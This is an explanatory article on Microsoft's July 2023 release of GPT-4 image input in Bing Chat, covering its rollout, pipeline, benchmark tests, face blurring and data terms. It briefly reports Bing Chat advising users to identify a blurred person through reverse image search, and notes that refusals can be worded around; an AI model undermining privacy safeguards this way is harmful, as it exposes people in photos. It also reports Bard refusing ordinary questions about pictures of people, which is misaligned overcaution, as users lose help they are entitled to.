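# Image input in Bing Chat (July 2023): the first broad release of GPT-4's vision

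## What Microsoft released, and when

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Users typed a question in everyday language, and Bing Chat searched the web and answered in full sentences, with links to web pages. According to Microsoft (2024), it could also write poems, jokes and stories, and it ran on several technologies from Microsoft and from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. One of these was GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model. A large language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, and one that does this well enough can hold a conversation, summarise a document or write computer code.

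Bing Chat initially accepted only text. On 18 July 2023 Microsoft added image input for nearly all users, under the name Visual Search in Chat. They could upload a photo of a building and ask about its architecture, or a photo of their fridge and ask what to make for lunch. The feature used GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V), the name for GPT-4 when it takes images as well as text, though it still answers only in text. OpenAI had shown this ability four months earlier but did not offer it in ChatGPT until late September, so for about ten weeks Bing Chat was the main place where the public could use it.

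### From the GPT-4 launch to the first trials

OpenAI presented GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The launch announcement, *GPT-4*, described a model that accepts any mix of text and images, including photographs, diagrams, screenshots and documents. Greg Brockman of OpenAI demonstrated it in a livestream for developers. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023) that the most impressive moment was probably when GPT-4 coded a working website from a handwritten note.

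Paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers whom OpenAI admitted from a waitlist could send GPT-4 only text. Image input remained a "research preview", and OpenAI was preparing it for wider use with a single partner, Be My Eyes. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* describes the company as a Danish startup that connects blind and low-vision people with volunteers, who help them with tasks such as identifying a product or finding their way through an airport. Be My Eyes put GPT-4 into its app as a "Virtual Volunteer" and tested it in a closed beta with a small group of its users.

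Microsoft had much closer ties to GPT-4 than most companies. Its cloud division, Azure, had designed a supercomputer with OpenAI for OpenAI's work, and Bing Chat already ran on GPT-4. On 4 May 2023, Microsoft dropped the waitlist for Bing Chat and said it was beginning work on visual search in chat, which would let users upload images and search the web for related content. (Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* from later that month confirm the date.) Bing's ordinary image search already accepted pictures as queries, but the new feature would also let users talk about them. Microsoft gave no release date beyond "coming shortly".

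Microsoft began the trials in June. In such a trial, which Microsoft calls a flight, the company turns a feature on for a share of its users and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) gave 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% as typical steps. It also quoted Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, who ran Bing Chat, as saying that the choice of accounts was "always purely random" because anything else would introduce biases.

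Parakhin's short posts on Twitter are the best record of the image flight. OnMSFT's *Microsoft testing image recognition and visual search in Bing Chat* (2023) collected the early ones. On 10 June Parakhin wrote "Started flighting". On 13 June he wrote that the first image-recognition flight was running, at 5%, and that a full release would not come that week. Microsoft first had to make sure that the feature was safe and "aligned" (behaving as intended) and did not make ordinary text chats worse.

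The test on five percent of Bing Chat was already large. Microsoft had counted more than half a billion chats in the product's first 90 days, or about 5.5 million a day. If that pace held into June, the test covered about 280,000 chats a day, although most of them probably included no image.

By 23 June the share was "a bit over 10%", still without mobile phones, according to a post by Parakhin reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Bing Chat set to launch image recognition very soon* (2023). He told users to expect the feature "for everyone in a few weeks", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is currently testing image recognition* (2023), and the general release came 25 days later. Meanwhile, people in the flight posted their own results, including an Egyptian temple that Bing Chat identified from a photograph and some German text that it read badly. The share had doubled in ten days,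 but Parakhin's posts contain no figures on safety or quality, so outsiders cannot see what Microsoft measured before doubling it.

### The general release

Microsoft announced the release, called Visual Search in Chat, at its Inspire conference on Tuesday, 18 July. In *Furthering our AI ambitions*, Mehdi and Spataro (2023) listed it third, after a business version of Bing Chat and the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs. They wrote that it used OpenAI's GPT-4 model and let "anyone" upload images and search the web for related content.

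Accounts of the exact day differ slightly. Mehdi and Spataro wrote that the feature was "beginning to roll out". MSPoweruser's *You can now search by image on Bing chat* (2023) reported that Parakhin posted the same day that the rollout was 99% complete and would finish the next day. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat makes Visual Search feature available for all users* (2023) also treated the launch as complete. A few days later, OnMSFT's *Microsoft unveils Bing Chat Enterprise and Multimodal Visual Search with GPT-4 model* (2023) put availability on Friday, 21 July. 18 July is the better date because Parakhin was in charge of the rollout and was writing while it happened.

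To add an image, a user clicked an icon in the chat window and then pasted a link to a picture, uploaded a file or took a photograph with the device's camera. The release covered consumers on desktop computers and in the Bing mobile app, according to a notice from Microsoft's Bing team, *Bing Chat Enterprise announced, multimodal Visual Search rolling out to Bing Chat* (2023). The feature was free, and OnMSFT reported that Bing Chat would stay free.

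When Bing Chat opened to anyone in May, users still had to sign in with a Microsoft account. In June, IBTimes UK noted that the chatbot worked only in Microsoft's Edge browser or the Bing app, and Neowin reported that Microsoft had suspended its tests in other companies' browsers after finding bugs, especially in Safari. These requirements were minor compared with a closed beta or a paid subscription, but people had to be willing to use Microsoft's software.

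On the first day, one user also told Parakhin that image search did not work together with the microphone, and that the chat's "live region" was broken for screen readers. A live region is a part of a web page whose changes a screen reader speaks aloud, so without it a blind user may not hear that an answer has arrived. Parakhin confirmed the problem, and Microsoft began looking into it. OpenAI and Be My Eyes had been developing the same model for blind users since March.

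Business users got image input about ten weeks after consumers did. Bing Chat Enterprise, the business version, went into preview on 18 July. It came at no extra cost with several Microsoft 365 business subscriptions, which gave more than 160 million people access, and Microsoft promised not to save the chats or use them to train models. It did not yet accept images, and Mehdi and Spataro said only that Microsoft was working to add them "over time". Microsoft (2023) announced image input for the business version on 21 September, and the next edition of its *Bing Preview Release Notes*, published the following week, listed the feature as available. The example in the notes was a traveller who photographs a power adapter and asks whether the plug will fit in Hong Kong.

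### In what sense it was first

Google's chatbot, Bard, began accepting pictures from the public five days before Bing Chat did. On 13 July, *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) announced that users could add images to their prompts. The feature used technology from Google Lens, Google's tool for searching with a camera, and was available only in English at first. MSPoweruser described Bing as lagging behind Bard in accepting images.

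But Bard ran on Google's own language models, LaMDA and later PaLM, rather than on GPT-4, as Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* Their paper shows how easy it was to miss what Microsoft had done. They write that Bard gave computer vision researchers a first opportunity to test a model of this kind, because the image input of models such as GPT-4 was not publicly accessible. They also mention Bing Chat's release on 18 July. Since Bing Chat used GPT-4, the public could by then give GPT-4 images, although only through Microsoft's search product and under Microsoft's rules. Researchers who wanted the model without a search engine around it still had to wait.

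A different objection is that Be My Eyes users had GPT-4V itself before Bing Chat users did. The numbers come from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Be My Eyes piloted its assistant from March to early August 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. On 7 August, the company renamed the assistant in *Introducing: Be My AI* (2023) and said that hundreds of iPhone users would soon be able to test it. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI also gave the model to more than a thousand other "alpha" testers over three months. All of these people were in test programmes, and the Be My Eyes pilot still had about 200 testers when Bing Chat opened to everyone.

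Bing Chat was the first product to offer image input on GPT-4 to the general public. In the usual sense of the word, the release came on 18 July. It could arguably be dated to June, when Microsoft was giving the feature to randomly selected ordinary users who had not applied to test anything. But users could not choose to join these flights, and nine out of ten still lacked image input in late June.

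### OpenAI's own release

OpenAI published the system card on 25 September 2023, 69 days after Microsoft's release, and described image input in it as "the latest capability we are making broadly available". Popular Science's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and talk to some users* reported that ChatGPT got the feature over the following two weeks, but only on the paid Plus and Enterprise plans. Scientific American's *The Latest AI Chatbots Can Handle Text, Images and Sound. Here’s How* described this as OpenAI's first release of a multimodal ChatGPT, meaning one that handles more than text. Also on 25 September, Be My Eyes said in *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) that it would extend its assistant to hundreds of thousands of users over the next several weeks.

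According to the card, OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, so at least six and a half months passed before its release in Bing Chat, and about nine before its release in ChatGPT. The training process was the same as GPT-4's. The model first learned to predict the next word in documents, from a large collection of text and images. OpenAI then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.

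Popular Science reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any version of the visual feature to the public until it better understood how people could misuse it. The system card describes how OpenAI studied those risks. Outside experts tried to provoke bad behaviour, and OpenAI tested how often the model refused risky requests. It also studied samples of the alpha testers' traffic from July and August for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out programs).

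The card presents its safeguards as steps that OpenAI took "prior to broad release", which is hard to reconcile with the dates. In July and August, while OpenAI was still sampling its alpha testers' requests, anyone with Edge or the Bing app could already send pictures to the model. The card's account of early access covers Be My Eyes and the alpha testers but not Bing Chat. The card mentions Bing only in the acknowledgements, where OpenAI thanks the people behind it, along with Microsoft's safety staff, for their "partnership on safe deployment and safety research".

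The thanks suggest that the two companies worked on safety together, and the Bing release may well have taught OpenAI something about how people use image input. But the card's figures, which are good evidence about GPT-4V in September, are weaker evidence about what Bing Chat's users had in July. OpenAI compares an early version of GPT-4V with the one it launched in September, and nothing in the card links either version to Bing Chat. Mehdi and Spataro named the model only as "OpenAI's GPT-4 model". Microsoft also added its own safeguards, such as software that blurred faces.

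In the 21 September announcement that brought images to the business version, Microsoft also introduced Copilot as a single name for its assistants in Windows, Microsoft 365, Edge and Bing. On 15 November 2023 it renamed both Bing Chat and Bing Chat Enterprise as Microsoft Copilot, saying the change would "simplify the user experience". By February 2024 the chatbot appeared on Microsoft's support pages as Copilot in Bing.

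## How a picture became an answer, and how good the answers were

When someone uploaded a picture to Bing Chat, Microsoft's software blurred any faces, then gave GPT-4V the picture along with the user's question, instructions, and search results. The quality of an answer therefore depended on both Microsoft's search product and OpenAI's model, and tests of Bing Chat in the summer of 2023 measured the two together.

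### From upload to answer

Microsoft describes the process in *The basics of Copilot in Bing*, an account of the product's design and safeguards. The text dates from February 2024, seven months after image input was released. By then Microsoft had renamed the product and added file uploads and a paid plan, so some details may differ from July 2023. The basic arrangement, in which a language model answers with the help of search results, goes back to Bing Chat's launch.

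After the blurring, Bing sends the language model four inputs:

- The prompt, which is whatever the user has just sent. Microsoft's definition covers images and speech as well as text.
- The recent conversation, so that a follow-up such as "how old is it?" makes sense.
- The metaprompt, a set of standing instructions from Microsoft that goes to the model with every message. Microsoft's example of a line from it is "communicate in the user's language of choice".
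- Text from the top search results, which the metaprompt tells the model to base its answer on.

Microsoft calls basing an answer on sources in this way "grounding". It considers an answer grounded if search results, Bing's store of fact-checked information or the earlier conversation support its statements. Bing shows the model's answer with references and a "Learn more" section that links to the source web pages.

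If a prompt is ambiguous, Bing may have the language model expand it into a more detailed one, and the user can see the expanded version in the chat history. Bing also checks prompts and answers for harmful content using classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. When a classifier flags something, Bing can withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search.

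This description is less clear about how a picture leads to a web search. Microsoft writes that the model may compare an upload with public images on the internet, using a numerical representation of what the picture contains. That would help with a famous building, but a photo someone has just taken of their own fridge has no copy online. The model may have described such a photo in words that Bing then searched for, but this is a guess.

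Grounding also does less for pictures than for text. The links let users check facts about the subject of a picture, such as when a temple was built. To check whether Bing Chat had read the picture correctly, such as how many people were standing in front of the temple, users had to look at it themselves, which a blind user could not do. Even with text, Microsoft warned, the model sometimes added information that was not in its sources. Early evaluations suggested that this happened more often with calculations, financial figures, exact dates and prices.

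### The difference from reverse image search

Google and Bing already offered reverse image search, which searches the web for copies of a picture or similar ones. It is a good way to find out where a photo came from, but it returns a list of matches, and the user has to work out the answer from those. If nothing similar is online, the search is of little help.

Bing Chat could do this kind of search too. *11 Practical Uses for Bing's Image Recognition*, an article in the newsletter Why Try AI, describes asking it for pictures with the same colour scheme as an upload. The article notes that Google had long offered similar searches, but that Bing Chat's users could also ask follow-up questions and discuss the results.

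A chatbot connected to a search engine might seem to understand a picture when it has only found a web page about it. Two early users tried to rule this out. In One Useful Thing's *On giving AI eyes and ears*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes uploading a meme that was too recent to be in the model's training data and that he had altered so Bing could not find it by searching. Bing Chat described the scene, read the text in the picture and explained why the meme was funny.

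Why Try AI tested Bing Chat on a new bar chart, drawn in Microsoft Paint with poor labels and a vague scale. Bing Chat worked out what the chart showed and could answer more complicated questions about it. This is stronger evidence than the meme. A search engine can sometimes match an altered picture but can't find a chart that has never been online, so at least in this case the model must have read the picture itself.

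### What early users did with it

Microsoft had suggested photographing a fridge to get ideas for lunch, and Mollick did roughly that during the trial. Bing Chat identified the food correctly, but Mollick found its creative recipes "mildly horrifying".

In his longest experiment, Mollick asked Bing Chat to act as a shoe designer. It looked up current trends and sent a description of a ballerina flat to Bing Image Creator, which draws pictures using OpenAI's DALL-E model. Before image input, the process would have stopped there, because Bing Chat could not see what DALL-E had drawn. Mollick uploaded the four results and asked for a critique and a better description. Bing Chat wrote that one design looked like a plain shoe with beads and sequins glued on, and that another had nothing to do with the original request. It then wrote a new description and, after another round of criticism, chose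 a design and wrote marketing copy for it, with very little input from Mollick beyond passing the pictures back.

Why Try AI repeated the best-known part of OpenAI's March demonstration, in which GPT-4 turned a handwritten note into a website. Why Try AI gave Bing Chat a crude page layout drawn in Paint and asked for the code of a landing page for an ice cream company. Bing Chat produced working code with suitable text. It also gave advice when shown a photo of a fraying carpet and asked, "How can I fix this?"

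The mistakes in these experiments were mostly about details. Mollick uploaded a picture of a poker game. Bing Chat recognised the game and worked out his hand, but it misread other cards and lost track of important facts until he repeated them. Why Try AI uploaded an AI-generated picture of a bungee jumper whose cord was not attached to her. Bing Chat described the cord as securely attached and did not find the problem even after hints. Its marketing copy for a toy ukulele mentioned hearts that were not in the photo.

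The bungee answer describes what a picture of a bungee jumper would normally show. A language model learns which things usually appear together, and that knowledge can fill in a detail it has misread. Why Try AI advised asking for a full description of the picture before relying on any answer about it. This would catch an invented heart, but perhaps not the error about the cord, which Bing Chat got wrong even when the user asked about it directly.

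All of these cases come from enthusiasts who picked what to test and publish, so we can't use them to estimate how often Bing Chat was wrong.

### Counting, locating and naming

Roboflow (2023) ran a more systematic test and published it on 7 July, while the feature was still in trials. The company provides tools for computer vision, which is software that extracts information from images. Many of its customers need exact output, such as the number and location of objects in a picture.

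Roboflow started with a public collection of pictures of workers in hard hats and tried four prompts, each on ten randomly chosen pictures. It used two prompts to ask in ordinary words how many people were in the picture, and another to ask for the number in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. In the hardest prompt, it asked for a bounding box (a rectangle that marks where an object is) around every person, with the box's centre, width and height given as fractions of the picture's size.

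Bing Chat was poor at counting people, although the prompt that asked for JSON worked much better than most of the others. It failed completely at bounding boxes, either giving no answer or making the boxes up. Roboflow graded each box as right or wrong, whereas computer vision researchers usually measure how much a box overlaps with the correct one. Measuring overlap would have given some credit for near misses, but little for invented boxes.

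When counting people or objects, Bing Chat was always right if there was only one, but otherwise it overwhelmingly favoured the number 12, even when that was far from the truth. This suggests that the model often produced a plausible number without counting. Roboflow also writes that most errors were only one or two off. That is hard to reconcile with a habit of answering 12, and Roboflow does not explain how both could be true.

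Roboflow then tried apples, again with ten pictures per prompt, and the results were consistently better. Bing Chat could also count apples by colour. Roboflow guessed that face blurring had hurt the counting of people, because models recognise people partly by their faces. This is possible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because pictures of building workers differ from pictures of apples in many other ways, such as how crowded they are and how much the objects overlap. A proper test would give the model the same photos with and without blurring, but Bing Chat users could not turn the blurring off.

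Bing Chat did much better at naming what was in a picture. Roboflow tested this with ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures, each labelled with the category of thing it shows. Roboflow picked 20 categories at random and one picture from each, then scored how close Bing Chat's answer was in meaning to the official label, with 100% for an identical meaning. Half of the attempts scored 100% and the other half averaged 73%, so the overall mean was 86.5%.

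Roboflow calls this figure accuracy, but accuracy normally means the share of answers that are correct, and a similarity score gives partial credit to wrong ones. If a picture shows a wolf, the answer "husky" is wrong but would score well because the two words are close in meaning. If only a score of 100% counts as correct, Bing Chat's accuracy was 50%. That is probably too strict, since some of the other answers may have been good descriptions in different words. The true figure is somewhere between 50% and 100%, but it can't be worked out from the mean similarity.

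The sample was also tiny. Getting 10 of 20 pictures exactly right is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 30% to 70%. And because ImageNet is public, some of its pictures may have been in GPT-4V's training data. Mollick tried to avoid this problem by using a recent meme.

Roboflow concluded that specialised vision models still "vastly outperform GPT-4" at specific tasks. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion and did not run any specialised models on the same pictures. Still, invented bounding boxes are useless to a factory, however well specialised models perform. Roboflow was quite positive about consumer uses, such as identifying everyday objects.

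### Comparison with Bard and LLaVA

The best numerical comparison of Bing Chat with its rivals uses LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), a benchmark from the developers of LLaVA, an open-source model that answers questions about images. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruction-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare several sizes of LLaVA with Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, and some had helped to develop LLaVA.

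The benchmark has 60 questions about 24 images, which include indoor and outdoor scenes, memes, paintings and sketches. "Conversation" questions ask for simple facts about a picture, "detail" questions for a long description, and "reasoning" questions for inferences from it.

A text-only version of GPT-4, which can't see the images, does the scoring. A person first writes a detailed description of each image. GPT-4 reads the description and the question and writes a reference answer. It then rates both the reference answer and the answer from the system being tested. The published score is relative, so a 90 means that the system's answers earned about 90% of the rating that the reference answers did, not that 90% of the system's answers were correct.

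A copy of the benchmark's documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, also gives scores for just the pictures without people. The developers added these scores because Bard sometimes refused questions about people and Bing Chat blurred their faces. The table shows both sets of scores, including those for a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) at its basic setting.

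| System and pictures | Conversation | Detail | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bing Chat, all pictures | 59.6 | 52.2 | 90.1 | 71.5 |
| Bard, all pictures | 83.7 | 69.7 | 78.7 | 77.8 |
| LLaVA-13B, all pictures | 64.3 | 55.9 | 81.7 | 70.1 |
| Bing Chat, no people | 55.8 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 72.6 |
| Bard, no people | 94.9 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| LLaVA-13B, no people | 62.2 | 56.4 | 82.2 | 70.0 |

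Bing Chat had the best reasoning score of the three and the worst scores for conversation and detail, even though the reasoning questions were harder. A reasoning question often has many acceptable answers, and a strong language model can write a good one from the gist of a picture and general knowledge, whereas a simple question about a particular object has one answer, which the model has to see. This fits the earlier tests, in which Bing Chat could explain a joke but misread playing cards.

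The product around the model could also have lowered the scores. Detail questions call for a long paragraph, but a search chatbot may have instructions to keep its answers short. The benchmark can't distinguish the effect of such instructions from poor vision.

The results without pictures of people are evidence that face blurring wasn't Bing Chat's main problem. If it had been, removing those pictures should have improved Bing Chat's results a lot, but its overall score rose by only 1.1 points and its conversation score fell by 3.8. Bard gained 6.8 points overall, presumably because it no longer lost marks for refusing, and its lead over Bing Chat grew from 6.3 points to 12. Roboflow could still be right that blurring made Bing Chat worse at counting people, since LLaVA-Bench mostly tests other things.

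Lu and colleagues warn that the benchmark is small and that the differences might not be statistically significant. A gap of two or three points means little, because LLaVA's score can change by more than that depending on how it generates its answers. It can build an answer one word at a time, or it can keep five candidate versions going and choose the most probable at the end, a method called beam search. Switching to five candidates raised the 13-billion-parameter model from 70.1 to 73.5, from just below Bing Chat to just above it. Larger versions of LLaVA scored between 73.9 and 74.8. These scores suggest that a free model was roughly level with Bing Chat on this test, but they don't establish that it was better.

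The choice of judge might have helped Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, because another version of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and gave the ratings. Bing Chat still did not rate above Bard.

The benchmark scores probably describe an earlier version of Bing Chat than the one Microsoft released on 18 July, although Qin and colleagues cited the benchmark as showing that Bard was ahead of the released version. The developers put the questions to both chatbots by hand and labelled Bing Chat's results 0629 and Bard's 0718. If these are dates, as they seem to be, Bing Chat's answers came from the trial version of 29 June, almost three weeks before the general release.

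Despite its lead, Bard was also unreliable at the tasks that Bing Chat had failed in Roboflow's test. Qin and colleagues tried Bard on 15 kinds of visual task, using selected examples and giving no overall score. When they asked where the door was in a photo of a room, Bard said there was no door. It also reported a single clownfish in a picture from a collection of underwater scenes crowded with sea animals.

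## How faces were blurred and images were kept

Microsoft blurred faces in users' pictures before GPT-4V received them. During the trial, people who uploaded pictures saw the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat", according to a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

Blurring faces stopped the model from recognising people by them, but Bing Chat could still sometimes work out who they were. The blurring also removed information that blind users wanted. Microsoft's promises about storage were clearer about the data its software derived from a picture than about the picture itself.

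### What the blurring hid

Microsoft said the software used "context clues" to decide where to blur and would "attempt to blur all faces". This wording allows for mistakes, but a Microsoft spokesperson told The New York Times that the company wasn't "sharing technical details" about the blurring, so outsiders can't tell how common mistakes were.

The model still received everything else in the picture, including hair, clothes, posture, surroundings and any writing. Microsoft warned that Bing Chat might describe someone as having a blurred face, which accurately described the image it had received.

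Microsoft's example of the limits of blurring is a photo of a famous basketball player on a court. Even with the face blurred, the numerical representation that Bing Chat could compare with public images would reflect the jersey's number and colour and the basketball hoop, which might be enough to identify the player.

The model could also identify some people with blurred faces without using the internet. In November 2023, Microsoft announced a newer version of the model for customers of Azure, its cloud service, where software also blurred faces before the model processed an image. Feyisetan (2023) explained in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service* that the model had learned during training to associate certain images with names, so it could still infer who a popular athlete was from a team jersey and number.

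Blurring a face therefore does not always hide the person's identity. It works well for a stranger in ordinary clothes on a street, whose face may be the only thing in the picture that could lead to a name. It is much less effective for someone wearing a name badge or standing outside a shop with their name on it. Famous people are especially easy to identify from context because so many labelled pictures of them exist.

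Bing Chat could also help a user identify someone even when it did not name the person. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that, after telling the user that the face was blurred, the chatbot recommended looking for the person through Google Images, social media or TinEye, a reverse image search engine. A user who followed this advice could give another service the original, unblurred photo.

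### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft wrote that it used the numerical representations of uploaded images only to respond to users' prompts and deleted them within 30 days after the chat ended. It also wrote that it did not store numerical representations of people from those images or share them with third parties.

These statements are hard to reconcile. The representation of the basketball photo is largely a representation of the player, so Microsoft can't both keep it for up to 30 days and not store it. By "representations of people", Microsoft may have meant data that could identify a particular person, such as a faceprint, which records the features that distinguish one face from another. The 30-day limit would then apply to everything else.

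Microsoft said that it blurred faces on upload so that "facial images are not further processed or stored". If so, any copy of an image it kept had blurred faces. It did not specify how long it would keep images, and committed only to keeping personal data from Bing's chat features no longer than necessary. Signed-in users could view, export and delete their stored chat history.

Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* gave the company much more freedom. Users kept ownership of what they submitted, but they gave Microsoft, its affiliates and its partners permission to use it "in connection with the operation of its businesses", which included copying, distributing, editing and publicly displaying it. The terms defined prompts as text, probably because Microsoft first wrote them before Bing Chat accepted images, but the permission also covered any other content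 that users provided, which would include an uploaded photo.

The terms set no limit on how long Microsoft could keep a photo and did not rule out using it to train models. This doesn't show that Microsoft displayed anyone's photos or trained on them, and its general privacy statement also applied. Microsoft's 30-day promise covered only the numbers computed from a photo, but a user could easily have thought it covered the photo itself.

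Microsoft's archive contains two undated versions of these terms from the Bing Chat period. The second adds a ban on using the service for facial identification. It also forbids users to upload photos of other people, taken without their consent, to process biometric information (body measurements that can identify someone). Microsoft therefore relied partly on its users to protect the people in their pictures.

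Microsoft also checked uploads for images of child sexual abuse. Its main tool, PhotoDNA, computes a short code, called a hash, from each picture and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Microsoft reported all apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires. It did not say whether this check came before or after the blurring.

### Why the companies hid faces

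Microsoft said it blurred faces to protect the privacy of people in the pictures. The New York Times published a fuller explanation in July 2023, mostly from OpenAI. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other OpenAI employees.

Agarwal was not surprised by this ability, since the model had learned from images and text on the internet. It was much less comprehensive than tools designed to find faces online, such as Clearview AI and PimEyes. GPT-4V was therefore unlikely to recognise a stranger photographed on a train from their face alone.

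Privacy law was a more general problem. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, including faceprints. Someone who uploads a photo of a crowd can't consent for everyone in it. Blurring the faces first may have reduced this problem for Microsoft, because software has to detect a face to blur it but doesn't have to identify the person.

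OpenAI also worried that the model would misidentify people. Agarwal said that it might make up a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or give one technology executive the name of another. A wrong name can do serious harm if, for example, the picture shows someone committing a crime.

The model could also make unwanted judgements about people it did not name, such as their gender or emotional state. In one example from OpenAI's system card, testers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, and it focused on her body weight and body positivity, although they had mentioned neither.

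According to The New York Times, a public tool that recognised faces would have gone beyond what US technology companies generally considered acceptable. Google already made an exception for celebrities, with a tool that recognised them and let them opt out, and OpenAI was considering the same approach. That approach could still produce wrong names, since a person who had opted out could look like one who had not.

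### Bard, Bing Chat and GPT-4V compared

Google's Bard had the strictest approach. The Decoder found that it refused to comment on pictures of people, famous or unknown, and deleted the pictures. This protects people in photos well, but it also prevents the chatbot from answering many ordinary questions, such as what kind of car a friend is standing next to.

Bard did not always apply this rule, and refused only some of LLaVA-Bench's questions about people. Another Google product, Google Lens, correctly identified Altman when The Decoder gave it a picture of him.

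Microsoft blurred only the friend's face, so Bing Chat could answer the question about the car, but users could not ask whether the friend was smiling or had closed their eyes. Blurring may also have made it harder to count people, although it had little effect on Bing Chat's overall benchmark score.

OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse certain requests. According to the system card, GPT-4V declines to identify a person or to judge whether two photos show the same person. It also refuses requests about sensitive traits such as age and race, and requests for conclusions that a picture can't support, such as which of two people is more dangerous. In one training example, a user provides a photo and asks about the person's personality type, and the desired answer is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

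To test whether the model could identify people, OpenAI used public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and photos of employees to represent less public people. It reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify them and reduce the accuracy of its identifications to 0%.

GPT-4V may still have been able to recognise the faces despite its 0% score. In its accuracy tests, OpenAI gave the model five possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. A score of 0% therefore shows that the model had learned not to give the right answer. These were also OpenAI's own tests, and a high refusal rate in them doesn't show how the model would respond to users determined to get around a refusal. OpenAI called its refusals for people "fairly broad but imperfect".

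A model trained not to identify people can refuse even when a jersey gives the answer away, and it can still describe a smile, which it couldn't do if the face were blurred. But blurring doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so a cleverly worded request that might overcome a refusal can't recover the face.

A company can use both blurring and refusals. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI was hiding faces from the version of GPT-4V in the Be My Eyes app, as The Decoder and The New York Times reported. The GPT-4V system card, published that September, describes the refusals at length but does not mention blurring.

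### The objection from blind users

Jonathan Mosen, the blind head of an employment agency in Wellington, New Zealand, had early access to GPT-4V through Be My Eyes. He used it in a hotel bathroom to identify the shampoo, conditioner and shower gel dispensers, and said it gave him exactly the information he needed. He also used it on a social media photo whose caption described a "woman with blond hair looking happy". He learned from GPT-4V that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask further questions, such as what shoes she had on.

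Then the app stopped giving Mosen information about faces and told him that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. He was disappointed and felt that he should have access to the same information as a sighted person.

Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 2023) made the same argument. The company accepted that identifying people raised complicated legal issues that would take time to resolve, but its users were asking only for faces to be described. Without those descriptions, they had difficulty checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos and social media. Be My Eyes also warned that the app might sometimes fail to process pictures of people, or refuse them, while the company looked for a solution with OpenAI.

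The objection is strongest for pictures that users take of themselves. A sighted person can look in a mirror without anyone's permission, and a blind person who uploads a selfie has chosen to share their own face. But software that blurs every face treats the selfie like a photo of a stranger. To make an exception, the software would have to confirm that the face belongs to the user, and doing so from the picture would require the facial recognition that the companies were trying to avoid.

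Another argument for blurring faces, besides privacy, is that the model might misjudge someone's mood or appearance, and a blind user would be less likely to notice. GPT-4V once gave Mosen a confident description of remote control buttons that did not exist. Still, this is an argument for warning users about errors rather than hiding faces, since the model could also misread the hotel dispensers, and OpenAI did not hide those.

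OpenAI largely accepted the objection. In the system card, it acknowledged that testers had repeatedly asked for descriptions of themselves, people they met and people in social media posts. It said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's faces "without identifying people by name". It hoped eventually to let blind people identify others as sighted people do, if it could address the concerns about privacy and bias. Microsoft did not mention any exception for blind users in its account of the blurring in Bing.

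### Faces and stored images after 2023

Microsoft continued to blur faces after it renamed Bing Chat to Copilot. In *Microsoft copilot photo upload function* (2024), a November post on a Microsoft support forum, a user complained that Copilot had covered the face in an uploaded photo with a blurred square and asked how to avoid this.

Azure customers had the same problem. In *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, De Angeli (2025) described asking two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, about the expression on a face. On Azure, the models commented on posture and other details instead, and described the face as blurry when asked directly. They could describe the expression when De Angeli used them through OpenAI's own developer service. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that Azure blurred faces before passing images to the models and that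 customers could not turn this off.

De Angeli's test was small and informal, but it separated the effect of the blurring from the model's ability better than the 2023 tests of Bing Chat did. It also showed that by May 2025 OpenAI let developers use its models to describe facial expressions, while Azure still prevented this.

By August 2026, Microsoft had changed how the consumer version of Copilot handled faces. Microsoft wrote in its privacy FAQ that Copilot might ask users for permission to process biometric data such as faces and hands. For example, Copilot might analyse someone's facial features if they uploaded a selfie and asked for help choosing a hairstyle. It could not do this if Microsoft still blurred every face before the model received the picture. Microsoft's new description of Copilot's safeguards, published on 18 August (Microsoft, 2026), does not mention face blurring.

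The new approach gives users the help with their own appearance that blind people had asked for in 2023. It is less satisfactory for other people in a picture. A user needs to consent only once for all Copilot features that use images or video, but can't consent for a friend or a passer-by. Microsoft therefore tells users not to share images of other people without their consent. As of April 2026, Microsoft also still forbade facial identification in Copilot's terms of use.

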